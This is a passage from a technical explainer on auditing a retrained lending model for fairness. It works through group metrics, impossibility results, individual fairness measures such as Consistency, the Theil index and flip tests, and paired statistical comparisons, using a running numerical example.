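A model is unfair by PPD if the success rate among accepted applicants differs between groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that this kind of difference matters in practice because, if the same score goes with a lower success rate in one group, whoever uses the scores has an incentive to treat that group differently. For example, a loan officer who knows that 83% of accepted applicants in group A repay, but only 71% in group B, may start asking group B for extra guarantees.

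PPD worsened because the updated model accepted a net 10 more repayers and 22 more defaulters in group B. To keep the group's repayment rate at 77.8% while accepting 22 more defaulters, it would have had to accept 77 more repayers, but the frozen model had rejected only 60 repayers in that group.

The same pattern occurred in the first study by Taka and colleagues. Retraining one model on all the decisions that participants had marked as unfair slightly improved DPR, EOD and AOD for gender, but PPD rose from 0.02 to 0.03.

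Chouldechova's paper contains an identity that explains the pattern. For any group with base rate p,

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR),

where FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of repayers whom the model rejects, or 1 − TPR. The identity follows from the definitions of the four cells in the confusion matrix, so it holds for every model. For group B and the frozen model, the three factors are 1, 40/140 and 0.70, and their product is 0.20. For group A they are 2, 60/320 and 0.80, which gives 0.30. Both match the table.

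Rearranging the identity shows what determines the repayment rate:

PPV/(1−PPV) = p/(1−p) × TPR/FPR.

The left side is the number of repayers for each defaulter among the people the model accepts. The right side is the same ratio for the whole group, multiplied by TPR/FPR, which measures how much more readily the model accepts repayers than defaulters. Group A has two repayers for every defaulter and group B has one. With the frozen model, TPR/FPR is 2.67 in group A and 3.5 in group B, so stricter screening in group B makes up for part of its lower base rate. After retraining, the values are 2.47 and 2.42. The error rates are now almost the same in both groups, which improves EOD and AOD but leaves almost nothing to offset the difference in base rates.

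### What no model can achieve

The identity also explains the impossibility theorem. In the hypothetical model, both groups have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%, so TPR/FPR is 2.67 in each. The PPVs, 0.842 in group A and 0.727 in group B, therefore differ only because the base rates differ. Retraining could not close that gap while the error rates stayed equal across the groups.

Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States by risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that the label was equally accurate for both races. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ this much, a label that is equally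 accurate for both groups must produce different error rates, so both findings could be true.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They required a score of 70%, for example, to correspond to a 70% success rate in each group. They also required the average score among people who succeed to be the same in each group, and likewise for people who fail. They showed that these conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or perfect prediction is possible. For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova's identity also permits a model that never accepts a defaulter, though real lenders don't have one. Such a model has a false-positive rate of 0 and a PPV of 100% in every group, even if it turns away many repayers.

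Equal acceptance rates also conflict with equal error rates. A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1−p) × FPR. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%, the model would accept 63.3% of group A and 55% of group B. The difference is the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model accepts defaulters at the same rate as repayers, as a lottery would. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyzes the conditions for satisfying both.

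Equal acceptance rates also limit accuracy. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that when acceptance rates are equal, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates, which is 16.7 percentage points here. Even a lender that knew in advance who would repay would have to make errors, for example by rejecting 100 of group A's repayers so that it accepted half of each group.

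*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair. However, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal predictive values can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. The second result doesn't help a before-and-after comparison on recorded outcomes, because the people in the held-out set have already repaid or defaulted.

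### How close a model can get

These theorems mostly concern exact equality, but few lenders would object to a gap of a percentage point or two. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) therefore asked in *The Possibility of Fairness* how often a model could keep several gaps small at once.

Bell and colleagues derived a formula for keeping the gaps between groups in false-positive rate, false-negative rate and accuracy each within a tolerance γ. If the groups' base rates differ by ε, the share of all possible pairs of false-positive and false-negative rates that allow this is 4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε². For the invented lender, whose base rates differ by 1/6, a tolerance of 5 percentage points gives a share of 84%. PPV is harder to equalise than accuracy, and Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for it, so they counted the solutions by computer. With a 5-point tolerance, they found many solutions as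 long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

They then used five real datasets, with 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a sensitive attribute. For each combination, they used an optimisation program to search for a list of people to select that kept the gaps in false-positive rate, false-negative rate and PPV within the margin. The program found one for 29 of the 32. For Taiwanese borrowers, whose default rates were 21% for women and 24% for men, it found one at every list length the researchers tried.

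Large differences in base rates made the task harder, especially when the outcome was rare. In a Ukrainian school examination in German, the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, and there was no solution for a list of any size. In an American dataset on travel times, the gap between races was slightly larger, but the base rates were higher, between 49% and 69%, and the program found solutions for lists containing 5% to 55% of the people.

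The invented lender could also get within the margin. Suppose a model accepted 80% of repayers in both groups, 20% of group A's defaulters and 15% of group B's. The PPVs would be 88.9% and 84.2%, so all three gaps would be 5 points or less. But this model is right 81% of the time, compared with 76% for the frozen one. If group A's acceptance rates stay at 80% for repayers and 30% for defaulters, the best rates the margin allows in group B are 85% and 25%. Group B's PPV would then be 77.3%, still 7 points below group A's. Bell and colleagues likewise conclude that better predictions make it easier to satisfy several metrics.

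In Bell and colleagues' experiment, the optimisation program made its selections using the true outcomes, which a lender doesn't know when deciding on a new application. The results prove that suitable selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on income and employment would make them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can meet all three of their conditions within a very small tolerance only if base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. A lender whose updated model has a PPD of 0.124 shouldn't assume the figure is mathematically inevitable, since a more accurate model might reduce it.

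### One adjustment tested in eight settings

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* shows how far the metrics can diverge in practice. The study applied ThresholdOptimizer, which sets a separate threshold for each group, to models in eight evaluations in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. It adjusted each model once to equalise rates of positive predictions, such as acceptance rates, and once to equalise error rates.

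For one model that predicted students' mathematics results, the error-rate constraint reduced the gap in error rates between the sexes by 64%, from 0.314 to 0.114. The constraint on positive predictions reduced the gap in those predictions by only 9%, from 0.237 to 0.215. A health-care model showed the reverse pattern, as the gap in positive predictions fell by 81% and the gap in error rates by 12%. Each pair of figures comes from two separate adjustments, not from a single updated model with conflicting scores. The results show that a tool's success on one metric is a poor guide to how much it can improve another.

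The adjustment reduced the gap in positive predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where that gap had been above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05.

In data from Lending Club, an American lender, one model predicted default 2.778 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, although actual default rates differed by a factor of only 1.44. The adjustment brought the ratio to 0.973, close to parity. But the adjusted model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quartile, compared with less than 4% of borrowers overall before the adjustment. About 20% actually defaulted. A lender that rejected everyone predicted to default would have rejected rich and poor at almost the same rate after the adjustment, but it would also have rejected about ten times as many people as before. The fairness constraint may not be the only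 cause of this increase, because the adjustment also changed what the thresholds were meant to optimise, and the study did not test the two changes separately.

### Choices that change the number

Two analysts can compute the same metric on the same decisions and get different results, partly because one may divide the groups' rates while the other subtracts them. The toolkit described in *Fairlearn* (2023) offers both options. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) bases its theory on ratios but notes that differences are more common. Suppose a frozen model accepts 10% of one group and 20% of another, and the updated model accepts 30% and 45%. The ratio improves from 0.50 to 0.67, but the difference grows from 10 to 15 percentage points. Ratios respond strongly to small changes when both rates are low.

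A ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts acceptances or rejections. The invented lender's DPR, which uses acceptance rates, rises from 0.711 to 0.837 and passes the 0.8 threshold. If the lender instead divides the lower rejection rate by the higher one, the ratio rises from 0.667 to 0.780 and stays below the threshold. Subtracting the rates avoids this problem because the groups' acceptance rates differ by the same amount as their rejection rates.

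AOD has two definitions. *AI Fairness 360* (2018) subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's and averages the signed gaps. The other definition averages the absolute gaps. Suppose repayers in group B are 10 points less likely than those in group A to get a loan, and defaulters in group B are 10 points more likely. The model is worse at telling repayers from defaulters in group B, but the gaps of −0.1 and +0.1 cancel, so the signed AOD is 0. The absolute version is 0.1. In the running example, both of group B's gaps have the same sign in each model, so the two definitions agree on the size, but that could change at the next update.

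The abbreviation EOD also causes confusion. It means equal opportunity difference in this battery but *equalized odds difference* in the post-processing study. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) defines equalized odds difference as the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rate. In the running example, both measures happen to fall from 0.100 to 0.040. If retraining had left group B's false-positive rate at 20%, equal opportunity difference would still have fallen to 0.040, but equalized odds difference would have risen to 0.120. A report therefore needs to give the formula along with the name.

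### More than two groups

When an attribute has several values, Taka and colleagues compute DPR from the groups with the lowest and highest acceptance rates. This measures the widest gap, but the groups at the extremes can change between versions of the model. Suppose the frozen model accepts 60% of single applicants, 50% of married ones and 40% of divorced ones, and the updated model accepts 60%, 40% and 50%. DPR is 0.667 both times, although the acceptance rate fell by 10 points for married applicants and rose by 10 points for divorced applicants.

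The post-processing study avoided this in its ratios by choosing the pair of groups in advance, which makes model versions easier to compare but ignores everyone outside the pair. A study can also compare each group with everyone else combined. If a model accepts 80%, 50% and 20% of three equally large groups, this comparison shows no gap for the middle group, because its rate equals the average of the other two. The safest choice is to keep the table of group rates and compute any summary from it.

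Acceptance rates can be equal for each attribute separately but differ between groups that combine attributes. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants who are younger women, older women, younger men and older men. It accepts 30% of the younger women and older men, and 70% of the older women and younger men. The acceptance rate is then 50% for women, men, younger people and older people, so DPR is 1 for both gender and age, but it is 0.43 across the four combined groups. Kearns and colleagues named this problem *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* uses their term.

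Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes difficult. Two genders, five marital statuses and five age bands make 50 groups, so a held-out set of 1,000 people has an average of 20 in each. Kearns and colleagues responded by weighting each group's disparity by the group's size. Bell and colleagues point out that base rates usually differ more between combined groups than between the broader groups they come from, so combined groups are also harder to treat equally.

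Very small groups can dominate a metric that compares only the most extreme groups. The COMPAS test data in the post-processing study included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's equalized odds difference was 1.000, the worst possible value, but it fell to 0.296 when groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded. Excluding such groups from every dataset also changed the study's main result, with the adjustment narrowing the gap in 13 of the 14 cases with large initial disparities instead of 9. Ferrara found that standard metrics often indicate false disparities in small combined groups, while fixed thresholds miss real disparities in large ones, and proposed statistical tests that adapt to group size.

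A minimum group size makes the results more stable, but it excludes people from the audit who may have the most reason to worry about how a model treats them. In the COMPAS test data, it excludes eight of 1,235 defendants. A lender can still publish the raw counts for groups below the minimum and combine records from several audit periods until the groups are large enough to measure.

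## Measuring how individuals are treated, and reading it beside the group results

A lender that leaves very small groups out of its group metrics still makes decisions about the people in those groups. Individual fairness metrics cover these people too, because they measure how each applicant is treated and need no minimum group size. They can also reveal problems when group rates are equal. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that deployed systems still treat individuals inconsistently when their aggregate metrics look acceptable. Consistency and the Theil index, the two metrics in Taka and colleagues' battery, are both called individual metrics but have little else in common.

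### Similar people, similar treatment

In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues turned the principle of treating similar people similarly into a formal definition, which *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) restates. Let p(u) be the probability that the model accepts applicant u, and let D(u, v) measure how different u and v are for the purposes of the decision. The model is individually fair if, for every pair of applicants,

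|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v).

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants have similar grades and test scores and went to the same school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The similarity measure ignores wealth and puts them 0.01 apart. The model gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the poorer one 0.7. This 0.2 gap is far larger than 0.01, so the model is unfair by that measure. If the measure had included wealth and put the two applicants 0.25 apart, the model's treatment of this pair would have counted as fair.

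The definition therefore depends on D but doesn't supply it. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested using the best approximation society could agree on. In the study *EARN Fairness* (2024), stakeholders without technical training chose among fairness metrics. Consistency ranked in the top three, but five participants worried that the way similarity is quantified could itself be biased.

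Yes-or-no decisions cause a further problem. A loan model with a fixed threshold accepts each applicant with probability 1 or 0, so it satisfies the definition only if there is a distance of at least 1 between every accepted applicant and every rejected one. In practice, somebody always just misses the cut-off. Fleisher cites a similar objection from legal philosophy, that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age.

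Auditors therefore measure how far a model departs from the principle. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) take every pair of applicants, divide the difference in their scores by the distance between them, and report the 99th percentile of these ratios. They also use Consistency, which needs only the decisions and a list of each person's nearest neighbours.

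### Consistency

To compute Consistency, an analyst finds the k applicants most similar to each person and compares that person's decision with the average decision of those neighbours. With ŷ equal to 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and n applicants, the formula is

Consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |,

where j runs over the k nearest neighbours of person i. If the model accepts someone along with three of their five neighbours, the difference is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is the share of neighbours who got the opposite decision. Consistency is therefore the average share of neighbours who got the same decision, and its ideal value is 1.

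The counts in the running example aren't enough to compute it, because they don't show who resembles whom, which depends on the features and their units. Suppose the model accepts P and R and rejects Q.

| Applicant | Income | Years in current job | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| P | $40,000 | 3 | Accepted |
| Q | $40,500 | 20 | Rejected |
| R | $42,000 | 3 | Accepted |

If the analyst measures income in dollars and uses ordinary straight-line distance, P is about 500 from Q and 2,000 from R, so Q is the nearest neighbour. If income is in thousands of dollars, P is 17 from Q and 2 from R, so R is the nearest. With k = 1, P therefore counts as treated differently from their neighbour when income is in dollars, but the same when it is in thousands. If the analyst keeps income in thousands but drops years in the job, Q is the nearest again.

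The choice of k matters just as much. Suppose the model rejects an applicant and their nearest neighbour but accepts the next four. The applicant's agreement with their neighbours is 100% for k = 1 and 20% for k = 5.

Consistency can miss discrimination when the features used to find neighbours include protected attributes. If gender carries so much weight that everyone's neighbours share their gender, a model that accepts all men and rejects all women has a Consistency of 1.

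For a before-and-after comparison, the lender should find the neighbours once, from the held-out records, and use the same lists for both models. If the analyst finds new neighbours with each model's own preprocessing, or adds or removes held-out records, Consistency can change even if the decisions do not. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, point out that a person's score can change when the reference population changes, even if the model's prediction for that person does not.

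Some applicants have no close neighbours, but the standard method still finds the nearest k people, however far away they are. Zhao and Ng instead count only people within a fixed distance and give more weight to closer ones. Their method counts each applicant as their own neighbour, so someone with no one else nearby gets a perfect score without being compared with anyone else. They therefore report separately how many people have neighbours to compare with.

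Consistency also depends on the share of people a model accepts. If a model accepts everyone or rejects everyone, all neighbours get the same decision and Consistency is 1. A lottery that accepts a share p of applicants has an expected Consistency of p² + (1 − p)², because two people get the same decision if both win or both lose. A lottery with the frozen model's acceptance rate of 56% would score 0.507, and one with the updated model's 59.2% would score 0.517. At 90% it would score 0.82, although it still does not use the applicants' finances. If Consistency rises after the acceptance rate has moved away from 50%, the increase may come partly from that shift. Comparing the models at the same acceptance rate removes this effect.

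Even the formula needs checking. The current documentation of AIF360, the AI Fairness 360 toolkit, prints the formula above, with five neighbours as the default. An older version of the AIF360 documentation prints

1 − (1/(nk)) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − Σⱼ ŷⱼ |,

in which the neighbours' decisions are added up instead of averaged. For a model that accepts everyone, each difference is |1 − 5| = 4. Dividing by k gives 0.8, so the score is 0.2 instead of 1. A model that rejects everyone would still score 1, which makes no sense for a measure of similar treatment and suggests a mistake in the printed formula. The code may have calculated the average all along. A lender with results from an old version can find out by running that version on a set of acceptances only: 1 means that it averages the neighbours, and 0.2 that it adds them up.

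### Finding the people behind the average

A Consistency of 0.9 among 1,000 applicants could mean that 500 people each got a different decision from one of their five neighbours, or that 100 people each got a different decision from all five. The second case is more worrying, but the average is the same in both. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues report that Waller and colleagues raised this concern about averaging in 2025.

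Waller and colleagues examine each person's difference before averaging. According to Zhao and Ng, Waller and colleagues add two summaries to the mean, the Proportional Consistency Score and Balanced Conditioned Consistency. Zhao and Ng report a violation rate, the share of people whose difference exceeds a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, the violation rate is 0% in the first case above and 10% in the second.

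Per-person scores depend on whether the analyst uses decisions or the probabilities behind them. Suppose an applicant has a predicted repayment probability of 0.5 and two equally close neighbours have 0.2 and 0.8. The neighbours' average is 0.5, so the applicant's difference is 0, although neither neighbour has a similar probability. Differences can't cancel out like this with yes-or-no decisions. Zhao and Ng compared their probability-based score with the decision-based one on two American datasets and found that the two often picked out different people. The correlation between the scores was modest for income predictions and close to zero in many tests on predictions of reoffending. A lender that wants to contact applicants who may have been treated inconsistently will get different lists from the two methods, so it has to choose a method before the audit.

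*What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) argues that an individual fairness measure should compare people and that any failure should produce finite evidence. In lending, this could be a pair of applications, one accepted and one rejected, that the lender can't justify treating differently. A gap in acceptance rates doesn't give a rejected applicant such a specific comparison to use in challenging the decision.

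They also argue that unfairness should have a direction, which consistency lacks. An accepted applicant with rejected neighbours lowers consistency as much as a rejected applicant with accepted neighbours, but only the second has an obvious complaint. The lender could count the rejected applicants most of whose neighbours were accepted, and compare what share of each group they make up. Suppose there are 30 such people under both models, but 20 of them belong to group B before retraining and only 5 afterwards. The number in group A has then risen from 10 to 25, although the total is unchanged. Ben-David and colleagues similarly adapt individual measures to show how harm is spread across groups, while keeping the evidence about each person.

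### The Theil index

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, object that Dwork's definition takes no account of what people deserve. If a model meets the definition, so does a model that reverses all its decisions. A lender could lend to exactly the people who will default and still treat similar people similarly.

They propose measuring unfairness as economists measure inequality of income. Each person receives a benefit b from the model, equal to the prediction minus the true label plus 1. With acceptance and repayment both coded as 1, b is 2 for an accepted defaulter, 0 for a rejected repayer and 1 for everyone whose decision matches the outcome. An inequality index then summarises how unevenly the benefits are spread. The Theil index, one of the family they consider, is

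T = (1/n) Σᵢ (bᵢ/μ) ln(bᵢ/μ),

where μ is the average benefit, ln is the natural logarithm and a person with b = 0 contributes 0 to the sum. If everyone has the same benefit, T is 0.

Because b takes only three values, the formula reduces to

T = 2 ln 2 × FP/(nμ) − ln μ, with μ = 1 + (FP − FN)/n.

On a given set of applicants, the index therefore depends only on the total numbers of false positives and false negatives. It doesn't depend on who receives each benefit, a property that Speicher and colleagues call anonymity and consider a virtue. But a lender that reports the Theil index as its only individual metric hasn't tested whether similar people got similar decisions, which is the principle most people associate with individual fairness.

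| | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positives | 100 | 126 |
| False negatives | 140 | 134 |
| Average benefit, group A | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Average benefit, group B | 0.950 | 1.030 |
| Theil index | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Part between groups | 0.00004 | 0.0005 |
| Part within groups | 0.185 | 0.184 |

The updated model makes 20 more mistakes, but its Theil index is slightly lower. For the frozen model, one more false negative would raise the index nearly five times as much as one more false positive. Denying loans to six fewer repayers therefore lowers the index more than lending to 26 more defaulters raises it. The index also counts each of those 26 loans as an unearned advantage, even if the loan mainly harms the defaulter.

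The last two rows show the *decomposition* of the index T into a part between groups and a part within groups, which add up to T. To find the part between groups, the analyst replaces each person's benefit with their group's average and recomputes T. The part within groups is the average of the groups' own Theil indices, weighted by each group's share of the total benefit.

Nearly all the inequality in the example is within the groups. The index rises from 0.177 to 0.187 within group A and falls from 0.197 to 0.179 within group B. Inequality between the groups grows about thirteenfold but remains less than 0.3% of the total.

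That growth occurs even though DPR, EOD and AOD improve. A group's average benefit equals its acceptance rate minus its base rate, plus 1, so the part between groups is zero when acceptance rates differ by exactly as much as base rates. Group A's acceptance rate stays 3.3 percentage points below its base rate. Group B's moves from 5 percentage points below its base rate to 3 above, which widens the gap in average benefit from 0.017 to 0.08 − 0.017 = 0.063. DPR improves because the acceptance rates are closer together, while the decomposition counts group B's rise above its base rate as added inequality.

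The decomposition can also show a disparity that doesn't appear in the total. Suppose a model made 100 false positives and 140 false negatives, as the frozen model did, but all the false positives were in group A and all the false negatives in group B. T would still be 0.185, but the part between groups would rise to 0.037, a fifth of the total. A zero in that row doesn't prove equal treatment, though, because a group with 10% false positives and 10% false negatives would have an average benefit of 1, the same as a group with no errors.

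Speicher and colleagues proved that reducing inequality between groups can increase total inequality. They compared the model with the least total inequality at a required level of accuracy with one chosen only to minimise inequality between groups. If the two models differ in inequality between groups, the second has more inequality within groups and more in total. In experiments on income and criminal-justice data, using a different index from the same family, they found that methods for removing group disparities could raise overall inequality in this way.

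### Flipping the protected attribute

In the *counterfactual flip test*, the analyst changes the protected attribute in each applicant's record, leaves everything else the same and runs the model again. The result is the share of applicants whose decision changes. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a special case of Dwork's definition, in which the two similar people differ only in that attribute.

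The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose flipping applicants' group membership changes none of the frozen model's 1,000 decisions but 30 of the updated model's, and all 30 applicants do better as members of group B. The updated model has learned to favour group B directly. Some people will regard that as overdue correction and others as discrimination, but the lender should know about it before deploying the model.

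A model that doesn't receive the protected attribute always passes this test, because changing an unused entry can't affect its output. It may still use a *proxy*, a feature that carries much of the same information. If most of group B live in one district and the model rejects almost everyone from that district, flipping the group doesn't change the decision, because the address stays the same. Fleisher notes that removing sensitive features often leaves bias in place for this reason. A result of zero therefore rules out only direct use of the attribute on the tested records.

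Flipping an attribute can also produce a record that no real person could have. Changing an applicant's age from 55 to 22 while keeping 30 years of employment gives the model a record unlike any in its training data, so its output may mean little. When the attribute is age, the analyst also has to choose which other ages to try.

*Causal counterfactual fairness* addresses proxies by asking what would have happened if the person had belonged to the other group all along. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, give the condition as

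P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides concern the same person, with features x and protected attribute a. The left side is the probability of decision y with the attribute as it is, and the right side is the probability if the attribute had been a′. The person's unobserved background characteristics stay fixed, but everything the attribute influences may change.

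Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who earn at least $38,000 and rejects a woman who earns $36,000. Changing only her recorded gender leaves her income below the cut-off, so the model passes the flip test. But if discrimination has lowered her pay by $4,000, she would have earned $40,000 as a man and received the loan, so the model fails the causal test. The loan records don't contain that $4,000 figure. The analyst needs a causal model of how gender affects pay to estimate it, and people who disagree about that causal model can reach different verdicts on the same decision.

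The distinction between a flip test and counterfactual fairness matters when lay people choose metrics. In *EARN Fairness*, five participants preferred counterfactual fairness because they believed it made protected features irrelevant. A lender that reports a flip test as counterfactual fairness may suggest more than the test can show.

### Do group and individual fairness conflict?

Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that group and individual fairness are often mathematically incompatible. Suppose a lender keeps its model and adjusts only the scores, as little as possible, until both groups have the same score distribution. If the distributions differed at the start, the adjustment has to depend on group membership. For example, the lender might lower the threshold for group B from 0.60 to 0.55. An applicant from group B with a score of 0.57 now gets a loan, but an applicant from group A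 with the same score doesn't. Using a single threshold would treat these two applicants alike but keep the difference in acceptance rates.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, replies that the conflict comes from applying the measures bluntly, without stating the assumptions behind them. In one of his examples, a bank finds that women have repaid less often than men. If the bank concludes that the difference reflects unjust conditions, such as clerks who allowed men more time to pay, it could aim for equal acceptance rates or use an individual measure that corrects for the injustice when deciding who is similar to whom. If it concludes that the difference comes from choices for which people are responsible, it could compare people on their uncorrected records or use a group measure that accepts different base rates, such as equal calibration.

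On this view, the conflict is between beliefs about why the groups differ, and each belief has matching group and individual measures. The rejected applicant from group A with a score of 0.57 has a valid complaint only if applicants should be compared by their uncorrected scores.

Binns's argument implies that a standard battery combines two opposing assumptions. DPR fits the belief that differences between groups are unjust, while Consistency computed on raw features fits the belief that they are not. A lender that reports both shouldn't be surprised if an update improves one and worsens the other. It could also compute Consistency with corrected features. If it believes that discrimination costs members of group B $4,000 a year, it would treat a member of group B who earns $36,000 as similar to a member of group A who earns $40,000. It has to choose the correction before seeing the results,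 since a correction chosen afterwards could make almost any model look consistent.

The reply doesn't remove every practical conflict. If pay discrimination explains only half of the difference between the groups, the corrected individual measure still allows some difference in acceptance rates, which DPR doesn't allow. The measures agree fully only when the lender attributes the whole difference to injustice. Leininger and colleagues describe a similar ideal world, in which protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome. Base rates are then equal, and a model can satisfy both group and individual fairness. They approximated this world by altering simulated data and American mortgage data, but deciding which effects to remove is still a moral judgement.

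Fleisher instead argues against the claim that individual fairness is the true definition of fairness and should take priority over group metrics. One of his four objections is that similar treatment isn't enough, because a college that rejects every applicant treats them all alike and still wrongs those who would have done well. Another is that choosing a similarity measure requires a prior judgement about which differences it is fair to consider, so the measure can't define fairness.

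His third objection is especially relevant to retraining on feedback. Some researchers learn the similarity measure from people's judgements and hope that individual errors will average out, but averaging preserves any bias those people share. A lender that collected both its "unfair" marks and its similarity measure from the same stakeholders could train their prejudice into the model and still get a good Consistency score.

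The last objection is that some values have no common scale. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire's test score then rises by 20 points, which clearly improves her application, but the committee still can't choose. If being undecided means that two candidates are equally far from an ideal student, Bridget's distance must equal Claire's both before and after the new score. But Claire has moved closer, so no set of distances can satisfy both conditions. The argument assumes that indecision means equality, when the committee might simply be unsure. The objection is also weaker for a lender concerned only with repayment than for a college with several aims.

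Fleisher concludes that auditors should use individual and group measures together and treat a clear violation of either as evidence of unfairness. His objections support that conclusion better than they support dropping individual measures, since group metrics also rest on moral judgements, and models that treat people badly can satisfy them too.

### Reading the results together

If the group gaps narrow and Consistency rises, the lender should also check the acceptance rate and accuracy. The combination is good news when it persists at the same acceptance rate and accuracy has not fallen, but a model can also produce it by accepting everyone. In the running example, a model that accepted all 1,000 applicants would have a DPR of 1, an EOD and AOD of 0, and a Consistency of 1. Its Theil index would be 0.060, about a third of the frozen model's, and it would pass the flip test. Only PPD would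 show a problem, at 0.167, and CDD would be undefined because there are no rejections. At $300 gained per repaid loan and $700 lost per default, the lender would lose $100,000.

When the group gap narrows but Consistency falls, the flip test helps to separate the possible causes. If many more decisions now depend on the protected attribute, the model has probably narrowed the gap by treating members of the two groups differently, and the lender has to decide whether it can defend that. If the flip result hasn't changed, the model may be using proxies, or it may have become more erratic near the threshold. To help tell which, the lender can look at the people whose decisions differ most from their neighbours'. A cluster of newly accepted applicants from one district suggests a proxy, while people with nothing in common suggest instability.

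The opposite result, a wider group gap with higher Consistency, can occur when a model relies more heavily on a few features. Suppose the updated model accepts everyone above a certain income and rejects everyone below it. People with similar incomes nearly always get the same decision, so Consistency is high if income dominates the similarity measure. But if group B is poorer, its acceptance rate may fall sharply. Computing CDD within income bands would show how much of the gap income doesn't explain. Whether the part income does explain is acceptable depends on why the incomes differ, which is the question Binns raises.

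When DPR and Consistency both get worse at the same acceptance rate, the lender can't blame disputed outcomes, because neither metric uses them. The lender might still prefer the updated model for its accuracy, but it would have to argue that the gain in accuracy justifies the loss in fairness. A worse Theil index is easier to contest, because it relies on the recorded outcomes, and recalculating it with reviewed labels might reverse the result.

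The Theil index and Consistency can also conflict. If a model corrects the decisions for a few applicants who repay despite having the same records as people who default, the Theil index improves and Consistency may fall. The lender would then wrongly reject fewer applicants who repay, but more rejected applicants could point to someone with the same record who got a loan.

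## Telling a real change from noise

The held-out set is a sample, and both models would have scored slightly differently on every metric with another 1,000 applicants from the same population. Some of the changes in the running example may therefore come from which applicants were in the set. Retraining adds more chance variation, because running the same procedure twice can produce two different models. A lender that compares many metrics is also more likely to see at least one change by chance.

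### Scoring the same people twice

Running both models on the same people keeps the base rates equal, and it also makes the comparison more precise. The two models agree about most applicants, and those applicants cancel out when the analyst subtracts one model's rate from the other's. To take advantage of this, the lender needs a *paired table*, which counts the people in each combination of old and new decision. For the repayers in the running example, it looks like this:

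| Repayers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both models accept | 310 | 136 |
| Only the frozen model accepts | 10 | 4 |
| Only the updated model accepts | 6 | 14 |
| Both models reject | 74 | 46 |
| Total | 400 | 200 |

The separate totals gave only net changes, but the paired table shows that 34 repayers received a different decision, including 14 who lost a loan they would have repaid. The lender can look up those 14 people and check why.

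If g of a group's n members gain acceptance and l lose it, the acceptance rate changes by d = (g − l)/n. Each person's change is +1, −1 or 0, and the estimated variance of d is the variance of those values divided by n:

Var(d) = [(g + l)/n − d²] / n.

For group A, d is (6 − 10)/400 = −0.01 and the variance is (0.04 − 0.0001)/400 = 0.00010. For group B, d is (14 − 4)/200 = 0.05 and the variance is (0.09 − 0.0025)/200 = 0.00044.

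The true-positive gap is group A's rate minus group B's. It falls from 0.10 to 0.04, a change of −0.060, because group A's rate falls by 0.01 and group B's rises by 0.05. The groups contain different people, so the variances of these two changes add, giving 0.00054. The square root, 0.023, is the *standard error*, which measures how far the estimate typically lies from the true change in the population. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about −0.105 to −0.015. If the lender repeated the audit many times with fresh applicants, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true change.

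An analyst who has only the four true-positive rates, not the paired table, might treat them as coming from four separate samples. A rate p in a sample of n people has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the four variances add up to 0.0028. The standard error is then 0.053, and the interval runs from about −0.164 to +0.044, so this analyst can't rule out that the gap grew, even though the data are the same. Two separate samples would need about five times as many people to match the precision of the paired comparison.

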